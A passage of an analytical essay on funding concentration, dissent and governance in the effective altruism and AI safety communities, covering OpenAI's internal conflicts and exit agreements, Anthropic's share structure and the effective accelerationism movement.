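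The Future Fund gave the movement a second large source of money but added less independent judgment, since Beckstead had come from Open Philanthropy. The regrantors were a more serious attempt to spread out decision-making, although *Doing EA Better* objects that the fund chose them, that they mostly shared the movement's standard views, and that the fund still had to approve their grants.

That approval had a purpose, because a harmful project needs only one funder to go ahead. If each of five independent funders mistakenly approves 5 percent of harmful projects, about 23 percent of those projects will get funded. This is a real risk in a field whose members worry about engineered viruses and dangerous AI.

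### "Democratising Risk"

A year before FTX fell, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who both studied existential risk, published *Democratising Risk* (2021). In it they criticized what they called the techno-utopian approach, which they considered by far the most influential in the field. They argued that it builds a particular moral ideal, a future of enormous technological growth, into what should be an analysis of danger, and that people with other values might find that some of its conclusions increase the risk of catastrophe. They also thought the field was too quick to dismiss the option of not developing certain technologies. In *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), Cremer wrote that by 2021 she and Kemp thought much of the field's methodology made no sense.

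In a forum post announcing the paper, Cremer said it had gone through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers, and that she and Kemp had lost "sleep, time, friends, collaborators, and mentors" over it. Many reviewers engaged with it generously, but some, often senior scholars, tried to stop its publication, largely because they feared it would offend funders. Others thanked the pair in private and asked them not to reveal that they agreed.

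The funders replied in the same discussion. MacAskill said he was sorry and offered to help fund in-depth criticism. Someone from Open Philanthropy wrote that whoever had predicted the funders' anger did not speak for the organization, and the head of EA Funds said EA Funds was also interested in paying for critiques. Other readers thought the paper deserved its rough reception. One complained that it covered too much, asserted more than it argued, and never gave the case for "differential technological development", the policy of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. This reader thought researchers should not lose funding for disagreeing, but could fairly lose it for repeatedly arguing badly. Another replied that this would let funders decide which ideas are bad.

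Cremer acknowledged that she and Kemp didn't know whether the fears about funding were justified, and they did not name the scholars who had tried to stop them. Their account is therefore better evidence of fear than of retaliation. Fear is enough to keep criticism out of print, though, and a funder's friendly comment can only partly relieve it, because a critic whose next application fails still won't know whether it was rejected for the critic's views or for the proposal itself.

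### "Doing EA Better"

About ten effective altruists, most of whom worked on existential risk, published *Doing EA Better* in January 2023 under the name ConcernedEAs. It is more than 20,000 words long, and they wrote most of it before FTX collapsed. They say the movement loves shallow critiques, such as a proposal to rate a project 12 percent higher, but resists deep ones that challenge its basic methods or prominent figures.

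The critics also describe close ties between funders and grantees. About a tenth of Open Philanthropy's staff had previously worked at a single Oxford institute, the Future of Humanity Institute. In 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund disclosed grants to grantmakers' housemates and friends. On the movement's forum, a well-established user's vote could count up to 16 times as much as a newcomer's. The critics said explicitly that they were not accusing the people they named of wrongdoing.

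Skeptical readers asked for an example of a good deep critique that the movement had failed to consider. ConcernedEAs cited *Democratising Risk* and their own post, and said there were few examples because people were afraid to publish. That may be true, but it makes the claim that critiques are suppressed hard to test, because a lack of examples would then count as evidence for it. A commenter on *EA is very open to some kinds of critique* argued that effective altruists reject some deep critiques because the arguments are bad, and that no movement would enthusiastically fund people who call it morally corrupt.

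*Doing EA Better* received at least 261 points on the forum, which suggests that the community can tolerate such criticism. But upvotes are anonymous, and so were the post's writers, who called themselves ConcernedEAs. They wanted the movement's institutions to send "costly signals", the kind of proof that communes ask of their members, that public criticism wouldn't damage their careers. They said they would probably stay anonymous until someone did.

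### Reforms after FTX

Effective Ventures hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed tens of thousands of documents and messages. It found no sign that anyone at the charity had known about the fraud. Halperin (2023), a Mintz investigator, noted that this matched testimony at Bankman-Fried's trial that only four people had known. Britain's Charity Commission found the charity's trustees had acted "diligently and quickly" after the collapse, according to *FTX-Funded Charity Effective Ventures Acted ‘Diligently’ Protecting Funds*.

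Neither finding establishes what leaders knew about Bankman-Fried's character or why they kept promoting him. Effective Ventures did not publish Mintz's report, citing witness confidentiality and legal privilege. *We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership* called for a broader inquiry that would publish its main findings. It cited Rebecca Kagan, a former Effective Ventures board member, who alleged that some leaders had been uninterested in reforms or investigations. It also argued that leaders had made misleading claims about reform, for instance by presenting changes to the charity's board as institutional reform.

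*EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV* says the charity now vets donors more rigorously and has hired more in-house lawyers. It is hard to tell whether the new checks would catch another Bankman-Fried. A commenter on MacAskill's post pointed out that CEA had described its donor vetting in February 2021, after trouble with an earlier cryptocurrency donor, and then took FTX's money.

The largest change was a plan, announced in December 2023, to turn CEA, 80,000 Hours, Giving What We Can and the charity's other projects into separate legal entities over one to two years, each with its own leadership and board. This should limit the damage a scandal or lawsuit at one does to the others and give the boards more chance to disagree, though the organizations can still depend on the same donor.

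Cremer had asked the movement to break up its big funding bodies, protect whistleblowers and give ordinary members some control over how funders distribute grants. *If EA community building could be net negative, what follows* calls it surprising how little public discussion these proposals received after FTX.

### Where the money comes from now

Funding for AI safety showed little sign of having become less concentrated by late 2026. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, put more than $205 million into AI work between January 2024 and roughly the end of 2025, according to Transformer, a publication whose main funder is Coefficient.

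Leclerc, in *Closing the Gap* (2026), estimates that AI safety received $110 million to $130 million in outside funding in 2024, about 60 percent of it from Open Philanthropy. That share is rough, since Leclerc also puts Open Philanthropy's contribution at $50 million to $63 million, or 38 to 57 percent of the total. No other donor gave nearly as much. Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund has given about $152 million since 2019. The Long-Term Future Fund adds less variety than it seems to, because roughly half its money comes from Coefficient, as Open Philanthropy is now called.

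Coefficient was on course to give more than $130 million in 2025, over twice as much as the year before. Leclerc concludes from this that concentration is getting worse, but that is true only if other donors' giving grew more slowly, and Leclerc gives no total for 2025. Still, a funder that doubles its giving in a year is unlikely to have lost much of its influence.

The biggest newcomer is Humanity AI, a group of ten foundations that in October 2025 promised $500 million over five years. At about $100 million a year, it could rival Coefficient in size. But its priorities are democracy, education, culture, work and security, and Leclerc notes that none explicitly includes alignment research. A researcher whom Coefficient turns down may therefore have little to gain from applying to Humanity AI.

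AI companies also pay for a good deal of safety research. They don't publish their budgets for it, so outsiders can't tell how much the field now depends on a few employers instead of a few donors.

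## OpenAI: splits, loyalty and the cost of leaving

OpenAI, one of the best-known of those employers, aims to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that matches people at most intellectual work. Its staff have repeatedly fallen out over who should control the company, and people who left have founded several of its rivals.

Elon Musk, who supplied most of OpenAI's early money, wanted a controlling stake. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified that the other founders asked Musk what would happen to this control when he died, and that Musk said it might pass to his children (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Weber thought inheritance was one way a group could replace a charismatic founder. Musk left the board in 2018, started the rival company xAI in 2023, and sued OpenAI for allegedly betraying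 its nonprofit mission.

Much of what outsiders know about OpenAI's quarrels comes from that lawsuit, in which the company's leaders testified under oath. In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The verdict therefore didn't settle whose account was right.

### The split that produced Anthropic

In late 2020 and early 2021 a group of senior staff left OpenAI, and seven of them founded Anthropic. They included Dario Amodei, who had led much of the research, and his sister Daniela. Dario Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that they hadn't left over OpenAI's deal with Microsoft or because they opposed selling products. He said it was unproductive to keep arguing with someone else's vision, and better to go and try your own with people you trust.

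Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist at the time, was on the other side of the dispute from Amodei. According to *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, a record of his testimony in October 2025, he had written that Amodei wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have another founder, Greg Brockman, fired. Sutskever thought Altman should have refused outright, and faulted him for saying neither yes nor no. He admitted that he didn't know Amodei's exact conditions.

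The two accounts are compatible. Someone who thinks AGI could be disastrous in careless hands will care a great deal about who runs the research, so a disagreement about safety can easily become a fight over jobs.

The people who left OpenAI to found Anthropic already had strong ties to one another. Several had worked together on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and two, Dario and Daniela Amodei, were siblings. They also had friends with money outside OpenAI. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first investment round and Sam Bankman-Fried its second. Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, helped run Open Philanthropy. They could leave OpenAI without giving up their friends, their field or their mission, so leaving was much easier than leaving a commune.

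### The removal and return of Sam Altman

On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman. Sutskever, a director, testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year but had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". When the independent directors asked for evidence, he sent them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Helen Toner, another director, testified that there was no single cause, and cited Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, said Altman would tell one person one thing and someone else the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Altman told the court that he was honest and trustworthy.

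The first news reports described a different dispute. Fortune (2023) repeated anonymous claims that Altman and Sutskever disagreed about how fast to commercialize AI. Others saw a battle between accelerationists and effective altruists, a reading that Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* describes. The later testimony is mostly about trust. OpenAI's new directors also commissioned a law firm to review the events. According to OpenAI's own summary from March 2024, the firm found a breakdown in trust rather than a dispute over product safety, and concluded that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

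One weakness of the memo was that much of it came from Murati. Sutskever had complaints of his own, but most or all of his screenshots came from her. He didn't check her stories with the other executives they concerned and, when a lawyer asked why, answered, "It didn't occur to me." He said he had since learned the importance of firsthand knowledge. He also kept the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. This made the stories harder to check, since the directors couldn't hear Altman's side of each episode.

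Sutskever hadn't expected the staff to "feel strongly either way". By the end of Monday, 747 of 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The employees wrote that the board had "undermined our mission and company". Sutskever apologized and signed the letter too.

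Both sides appealed to the mission. Sutskever recalls executives telling the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. He remembers Toner replying that the company's destruction would be consistent with it. Her reply has some basis in OpenAI's 2018 charter, in which the company promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that gets close to AGI first, and to help it instead. That weekend the directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership, largely undoing the earlier split. Sutskever opposed it, and the talks soon ended because of practical obstacles Anthropic had raised.

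Altman returned within days. Sutskever, Toner and Tasha McCauley lost their seats on the board, and the former Twitter chairman Bret Taylor and the economist Lawrence Summers joined it. No rival organization formed at the time, because the staff got what they wanted and didn't need to move to Microsoft.

### Why almost everyone signed

The 747 signatures may reflect financial interest as well as Altman's charisma, because many employees had money at stake. Even an employee who doubted his honesty could still have had a financial reason to want him back. When the board fired him, OpenAI was close to completing a sale of employee shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. Clark, Holmes and Victor report in *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that by that Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell expected the sale to collapse or to go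 ahead at a lower price. It went through at the original valuation after Altman returned, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024).

Threatening to quit also carried little risk, because Microsoft had promised to hire anyone who came and the head of Salesforce had offered to match researchers' pay. Even an uncommitted person had more reason to sign the letter than to refuse, so a signature was weak evidence of commitment. By Monday night only 23 people had not signed, and they would still have to work with the other 747.

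Sutskever and Murati signed, though together they had supplied much of the case against Altman. Sutskever testified that he wanted to save the company and wasn't worried about losing his equity. Some signers no doubt admired Altman, but it's impossible to tell from the signatures how many did.

Murati and many other staff also posted the slogan "OpenAI is nothing without its people", Fortune (2023) reported. It expressed loyalty to colleagues and was a fair description of their bargaining power. In *The Atlantic*, Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported that Sutskever led staff in chanting "Feel the AGI!" at a holiday party, and that at a leadership retreat he burned a wooden effigy representing AI that humans had failed to align.

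In Kanter's terms such rituals are communion, though sales teams also use chants. If the rituals gave Sutskever any authority over the staff, it didn't last. Within a year of the chant, nearly everyone at the company had signed a letter opposing a decision he had helped make.

### The safety researchers leave

Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the superalignment team together, resigned in May 2024. The team had worked on controlling AI much smarter than people, and OpenAI soon dissolved it. Leike said that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". According to Time, Altman acknowledged that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. Sutskever testified that he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better, and didn't give safety as his reason for leaving. He founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Levy, a colleague from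 OpenAI, and the investor Daniel Gross.

Others left over trust. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, wanted better accountability, documentation and decision-making. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and governance, had lost confidence that OpenAI's leaders would handle AGI responsibly. That June he and other current and former staff went public with their complaints. He said OpenAI's people were "recklessly racing" to build AGI first, in an interview quoted in Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*

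These researchers went to different organizations rather than leaving as a faction. Sutskever started a company, Kokotajlo later founded a forecasting nonprofit, and Leike announced a move to Anthropic within two weeks of resigning. By then, a discontented safety researcher could apply for a job at Anthropic, whose founders had needed to raise money and build a company three years earlier.

Making it easier to leave OpenAI helps the people who go, but it may make those who stay more alike. If the most worried researchers go to a rival, average concern at OpenAI falls, as in Yudkowsky's account of evaporative cooling in groups. Nobody has published before-and-after surveys of OpenAI's staff, so the size of this effect is unknown.

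### The exit agreements

The same month, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing OpenAI staff received an agreement forbidding them to criticize the company for the rest of their lives, which explained why so few former employees had spoken against it. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes her as saying that even acknowledging the agreement existed would violate it.

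OpenAI enforced this through equity. Employees earn, or "vest", their stake over several years, and vested equity normally belongs to them whether they stay or go. But an OpenAI termination letter that Hasnain quotes required anyone with vested units to sign a release within 60 days "in order to retain such Units". Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reports that some people had only a week to decide. Other provisions let the company stop former staff from selling their equity. Business Insider reported that a California employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

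Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He called the provision embarrassing and wrote that he "did not know this was happening and i should have". Piper then published company documents from April 2023 that contained such provisions and had Altman's signature. The documents make his explanation harder to accept, though they don't prove that he had read or remembered the clause. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had caught it about a month earlier.

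A threat can work even if the company never carries it out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a departing researcher has $2 million in vested equity and sees a 10 percent chance of losing it by refusing to sign. Refusing costs $200,000 on average, and the researcher gains only the freedom to make criticisms that will annoy former colleagues. Most people would sign. Kokotajlo refused and said publicly that it had cost him a lot of money, according to Neowin's *OpenAI reportedly threatened ex-employees of their vested equity if they criticize publicly*.

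The secrecy clause did further damage. When hundreds of former employees have nothing bad to say about a company, outsiders will reasonably take that as a good sign. They would give that silence much less weight if they knew the employees had promised not to criticize the company, but OpenAI had also made the employees promise to keep that agreement secret.

On May 23, 2024, OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested units. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was releasing most former staff from those clauses. OpenAI apologized and dropped the clauses from its standard paperwork. According to Quartz, the release excluded agreements in which both sides had promised not to criticize each other. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* noted that few people had publicly confirmed their release. In July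 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had barred criticism. It said it had stopped using such terms routinely and wouldn't enforce them against people raising safety concerns. No report has accused Anthropic of threatening vested equity.

### Equity and a commune's property

Startup employees often accept a lower salary in return for equity, so they put years of work into something that may turn out to be worthless. Kanter called this investment. Joshua Achiam, a longtime safety researcher at OpenAI, testified that his equity was worth more than $10 million, according to The American Bazaar (2026). Brockman put his own at about $30 billion, as FOX 10 Phoenix's *Federal court rejects Elon Musk’s claims against OpenAI* reported.

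People are most reluctant to leave a group when they would lose what they have invested in it. Some communes kept a member's property when the member left. Equity normally works this way only until it vests, after which an employee can resign and keep it. OpenAI's exit agreements made vested equity forfeitable again, so it was more like a commune member's property than ordinary stock is.

Even so, stock differs from anything the communes offered because employees can sell it. A pending share sale is a reason to stay for a few more months, but an employee who has just sold a million dollars' worth has less to fear from quitting. Competitors can also buy people out. And employees regularly learn the market value of their stock, so they would lose this reason to stay if OpenAI's prospects collapsed, whereas a religion can promise a reward that nobody living can check.

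Equity also attracts people who don't share the mission. Jessica Taylor took a pay cut to work at MIRI, but a job at OpenAI can make someone rich, so taking one is little evidence that they believe in the mission.

A former employee can also keep a stake for years. Sutskever testified in May 2026 that his was worth about $7 billion, up from $5 billion the previous November, according to Republic World. He had left two years earlier and was running a competitor. Someone in this position loses money if their criticism does real harm to OpenAI, even now that the company has withdrawn its clauses. Such a stake doesn't always prevent criticism, though. Sutskever told the same court that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", as 93.5 The Lloyd reported.

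For some employees, financial motives and belief in AI reinforce each other. The journalist Jasmine Sun, who has interviewed researchers at several leading AI companies off the record, described their motives to Zershaaneh Qureshi in June 2026. Some are optimistic about what AI will do for humanity, some think someone will build it regardless, and some want to avoid joining a "permanent underclass" once machines do most of the work. To someone who expects wages to collapse within a few years, owning part of an AI company looks like the safest option, so a firmer belief in the technology makes it harder to leave. Sun gave no figures for how common each motive is.

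### What employees can publish

OpenAI also influences what its researchers study, partly by deciding what they may publish. Jacob Hilton, who worked there from 2018 to 2023, told Transformer that he had been fairly well insulated and had room to do research with no obvious commercial use. From around 2022, OpenAI and DeepMind tightened their control over what staff could publish.

Another former OpenAI employee, speaking anonymously for fear of professional retaliation, described the review process as an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who looked for unflattering implications. Most comments from outside the research team, he said, concerned appearances rather than whether the work was sound. A researcher who expects a paper to get stuck in review will ask, as he put it, "Why would I pour all this time into it?"

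The reviewers may therefore never see the work they discouraged. Grant applicants make the same calculation when they guess what a funder will like, but an employee can't send the idea to a different funder. The company may also own the code and the unreleased model that the experiment needs.

A former researcher also told Transformer that OpenAI set a "much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. Suppose a company's researchers have 50 reassuring findings and 50 worrying ones, and reviewers approve 90 percent of the reassuring findings and half of the worrying ones. Readers will see 45 reassuring papers and 25 worrying ones. Even if every paper is accurate, they may conclude that the evidence favors optimism by almost two to one.

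Companies have legitimate reasons to review papers, since a paper might reveal a trade secret or explain how to misuse a model. MIRI also kept research private to prevent harm. But a company that sells the product under study has a financial reason to call an embarrassing result dangerous, and outsiders can't compare the papers it releases with the ones it holds back. The evidence about OpenAI's reviewers comes from very few people, so it can't show how often the reviewers block sound work.

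### Founders' control at Anthropic

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, whose board had the legal power to fire the chief executive. Nearly three years later the board used that power, but he was reinstated. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 to sell shares to the public, sets out the company's own arrangements, including five kinds of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in profits |
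|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9 percent in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | 50.1 percent on most matters, including the directors the trust doesn't choose | No |
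| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |

The founders need the special share because they own little of the company. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO* reports that Dario Amodei has about 2 percent. All seven founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, and they can do so without losing control. The pledge would cost them a fortune, so it is some evidence that they aren't motivated by money, but it doesn't show how they would use their power.

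Weber expected a founder's personal authority to turn gradually into offices and rules. The trust resembles an office, since its powers stay the same whoever the trustees are, but the founders' share at Anthropic writes the authority of seven particular people into the rules. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, the share is voted in the same proportions as the public's stock if most of the founders can't agree. It disappears once the founders' company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days, whereas in Altman's story Musk's children might have inherited OpenAI.

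Founders don't need charisma to keep control of a company. Lichtenberg reports that 41 percent of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, and investors may accept founder control simply because they expect to make money. Anthropic's founders also have to act as a group, which should restrain any one of them more than followers could restrain a sole leader.

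It is less clear who could stop all seven founders. The trust's directors hold a majority of the board seats, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them. If so, Anthropic's staff would have a formal version of the power that OpenAI's staff used in November 2023. They might also have similar reasons to side with the founders, including the value of their shares.

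The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. Four of the five seats are filled. The trustees are Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist; and Neil Shah, a health executive who once helped run GiveWell, a charity evaluator with close ties to effective altruism. Most built their careers far from the circles that produced Anthropic, so they have less to lose socially by disagreeing with its founders. But Mowshowitz considers the trust a body for good governance rather than AI safety, and trustees without expertise in AI safety may have to ask the people they oversee whether a model is dangerous.

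## Effective accelerationism: a movement defined by its opponents

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic fell out over who should control AGI, though they agreed that it could be dangerous. Effective accelerationists see more danger in the people who want to slow AGI development than in AGI itself.

The movement began on Twitter in 2022 with a handful of pseudonymous users. Two of them, Beff Jezos and bayeslord, talked in Twitter Spaces, the site's live audio rooms. In *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), a rough transcript of a later conversation on diyhpl.us, bayeslord remembers audiences of five to twenty people at three or four in the morning. Jezos recalls that they "started ripping on EAs and AI safety" and bonded over it. Jezos announced the movement in May 2022 and, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, admits that the announcement was a bit of a "shitpost".

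In December 2023, *Forbes* named Guillaume Verdon as the physicist behind the Jezos account. He had left Google and was running an AI hardware startup called Extropic. *Forbes* said the account's growing influence made its owner's identity a matter of public interest. Pirate Wires' *thot police forbes has doxed beff* objected that Verdon had little power and that the magazine had named him against his wishes.

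### From thermodynamics to free markets

In July 2022 Jezos and bayeslord set out their doctrine in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They started from the physicist Jeremy England's theory that matter in a flow of energy, such as sunlight, tends to arrange itself in ways that absorb and dissipate more of it. On their account, life is matter that has become very good at this, and intelligence helps living things find more energy. They described companies and states as larger organisms made of people, and capitalism as another form of intelligence because it moves resources to the organisms that use them best. They concluded that people should follow the "will of the universe" and help civilization grow. They didn't insist that civilization stay human, and declared "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

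Truthdig points out that England's theory is speculative and that he never extended it to economics. Even if the theory is right, a tendency in nature doesn't tell anyone what to do. A commenter under the original post imagined a doctor who won't treat a middle-aged woman's cancer because the nutrients in her body could feed younger organisms. Also, if thermodynamics guarantees growth, regulators can't stop it, and if they can stop it, the universe has no fixed direction for anyone to follow.

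Verdon and bayeslord also made an argument that doesn't depend on this physics. The statistician Ronald Fisher proved that natural selection raises a population's average fitness faster when fitness varies more. Something similar happens in markets. If two companies start at the same size, and one grows 10 percent a year while the other doesn't grow, together they grow 5 percent in the first year. Twenty years later the first is nearly seven times as large as the second, and the pair grows 8.7 percent a year. Two companies that each grew 5 percent a year would still be growing 5 percent. Regulators who make every company behave alike remove the variation that lets the better ones take over.

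The argument works when a company that fails only shrinks. AI safety researchers fear a failure that would be disastrous for everyone, and more variation would also create more chances for that to happen.

### The case for speed

Most people who adopted the label probably cared more about stagnation than entropy. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, joined Jezos and bayeslord on Twitter in early 2023. He argued that the trouble since the 1970s had been too little change, and that everyone can become better off while an economy grows, but politics turns into a fight over shares once growth stops. Jezos answered "Nailed it" when Andreessen asked whether this was effective accelerationism.

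That October Andreessen published a longer version, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), which argues that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology, and that only technology can supply it forever. He credits technology with ending famines, lighting homes and preventing disease. His main example of harmful caution is nuclear power. In 1973 President Nixon called for a thousand reactors by 2000, but the country never built them. The example is strong because coal smoke has killed far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear accidents have. Nobody can identify the people it killed, and no official had to answer for their deaths.

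Caution has a better record than Andreessen allows. In 1960 an American drug regulator, Frances Kelsey, held up approval of thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. Leaded gasoline and asbestos did enormous harm before governments restricted them. Andreessen's examples are nearly all successes, and a fair tally would also include the products that regulators were right to stop.

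He also writes that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and that preventing a life-saving AI is a form of murder. A commenter on *what is up with e acc* compares it to banning penicillin, and adds that this assumes a rogue AI is extremely unlikely. How unlikely it would have to be depends on how many deaths AI could prevent. About 60 million people die each year. Even if AI could prevent all of those deaths, a year's delay would save more lives than were lost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points, since eight billion people are alive. If AI would save a million people a year, the threshold falls to about one in 8,000. Verdon puts the risk at "zero or near zero", so for him no delay could be worth it. Someone who accepts a risk of several percent could still oppose a delay because they think it wouldn't make AI safer or that governments would never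 lift it.

Accelerationists also worry about who would enforce a slowdown. A 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which asked how civilization could survive if some future invention made mass destruction easy, alarmed Bayeslord. Bostrom considered worldwide surveillance and much stronger global government as measures such a world might need, but he didn't propose introducing them at once. Bayeslord saw politically connected people such as Sam Bankman-Fried gaining influence and feared that this kind of control could arrive quickly. Many accelerationists would rather have a large number of competing AI systems that anyone can download and modify than a few supervised by officials. People can share this fear of concentrated power whether or not they doubt that AI will kill everyone.

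### Knowing what it is against

In his manifesto, Andreessen lists enemies at length, including stagnation, bureaucracy and the precautionary principle, and says they are bad ideas rather than bad people. He also describes a sixty-year "demoralization campaign" under names such as "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "risk management". Fortune (2023) read the manifesto as largely an attack on his opponents. Instead of citations, Andreessen lists "patron saints", including Jezos, bayeslord and John Galt, the hero of an Ayn Rand novel.

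Accelerationists called their opponents "doomers", for expecting AI to kill everyone, and "decels", short for decelerationists. *Tech Strikes Back* is sympathetic to the movement but finds it clearer about what it opposes than about what it wants. In November 2023, the reporter Kevin Roose went to a party in San Francisco where hundreds of people danced under a banner reading "Accelerate or Die". He writes in *The Automation Race* that shared scorn for doomers and decels was part of what had brought the group together.

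The two sides agree on more than their insults suggest. Truthdig calls their disagreement a family dispute because leading effective altruists and accelerationists both hope for a huge civilization spread through space and fear stagnation. Verdon himself says they agree on quite a few things. Katja Grace, who studies AI risk and writes the blog worldspiritsockpuppet, noticed in *what is up with eacc* that optimists interviewed for a documentary mostly said things that AI safety researchers also believe, such as that AI could cure diseases. If the two sides share so many beliefs, members may judge who belongs more by a common enemy than by a common doctrine.

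Grace suspects that the movement barely exists. In her view, it is kept alive by opponents who are annoyed at it and journalists who need someone to quote against AI safety. She had spoken to only about three accelerationists, all with very different and unorthodox views, and as a safety researcher she isn't neutral. But nobody has a reliable count of members. Even counts of Jezos's followers from the same week of December 2023 differ, with Pirate Wires reporting 50,000 and Santiago Cortés, in *E/acc rising*, reporting 67,100. Some of those people were surely following him to argue.

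### Joining takes a few seconds

A person joins by adding "e/acc" to an online profile. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* describes looking for reasons not to adopt the label, finding none, and adopting it. The label reveals little about commitment, because someone who barely cares about the cause can use it as easily as a devoted follower.

Effective accelerationism has very little in common with Kanter's six processes of commitment. Members hand over no property, confess no faults and don't need to drop their old friends. The movement held parties and weekend programming events but showed few signs of communal living. Verdon told one Twitter audience that he had wanted an ideology in which engineers were heroes, because friends working on powerful technologies had become depressed by hearing that they were bad people. Members get this real benefit without having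 to make sacrifices for it.

A group like this should grow quickly because membership requires no sacrifice, but members should also leave just as quickly because they lose nothing by going. The prediction about departures is based more on reasoning about what people lose by leaving than on the commune studies, which examined people who lived together.

Charisma mattered less than it did at MIRI or Leverage. Accelerationists described the movement as leaderless, and Verdon had no jobs, grants or housing to offer them. He had a talent for memes, and on Twitter he described the movement as "a meta-religion" and as "not a cult". Roose saw no drop in his followers' enthusiasm when *Forbes* revealed his identity.

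It was also easy to disagree. By late 2023 the movement had at least seven offshoots with their own labels. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed d/acc, which would speed up defensive technologies in particular. Nobody had the authority to forbid it, and people who preferred Buterin's version only had to change their label from e/acc to d/acc.

### The Warwick circle

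An earlier group of accelerationists asked much more of its members. In 1995 the cultural theorist Sadie Plant started the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit at the University of Warwick in England. After she left in 1997, the philosopher Nick Land became its central figure. Land saw capitalism and technology as a single runaway process that would eventually leave humans behind. He and his students combined philosophy with science fiction, dance music and the occult.

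The university never fully recognized the unit, and Land left his post in 1998. The group carried on in nearby Leamington Spa, where it no longer had to satisfy examiners or colleagues, and drifted apart within a few years. Robin Mackay, a former student, later wrote about Land's mental breakdown. When the group left the university, it lost its salaries and an audience that was free to disagree, although it had already been heading in a strange direction.

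Land later endorsed far-right ideas about race and authoritarianism. His vocabulary has outlasted the group. Noys (2025) says in *The Corpse of Accelerationism* that effective accelerationists borrow from Land, and Andreessen credits him with the phrase "techno-capital machine". Andreessen writes that the machine works for people, whereas Land expected it to dispense with them.

### After the label faded

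Effective accelerationism faded as a label within a few years. Nadia Asparouhova, who had written about it sympathetically, said in Marketplace's *Trump's election syncs up with tech backlash against gloom and guilt* (2025) that the label had probably peaked in 2024 and given way to a wider confidence across the technology industry. A 2026 LessWrong post, *the slow death of the accelerationist*, describes the movement as mostly dead. According to the post, believing in AI no longer set people apart once everyone agreed that AI mattered. A commenter thought the movement had faded because it got what it wanted.

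These are opinions, and they fit the prediction of weak loyalty almost too easily. People might have dropped the label because they no longer believed in acceleration, because they thought they had won, or because AI was becoming unpopular and they had tired of the joke. To find out, someone would have to ask people who used the label in 2023 what they believe now. Academic fieldwork on the movement is scarce, and most of what outsiders know comes from its founders' posts, reporters' visits and critics' essays.

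Opposition to AI regulation has lasted better. In September 2026, *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) described President Trump as having an "accelerationist AI doctrine". David Sacks, a venture capitalist and formerly the White House's "AI czar", kept his influence after leaving that post. *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026) was already describing him as a former official in June, but in September CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* called him Trump's top adviser on AI and quoted him as saying that fears about AI were "becoming a panic".

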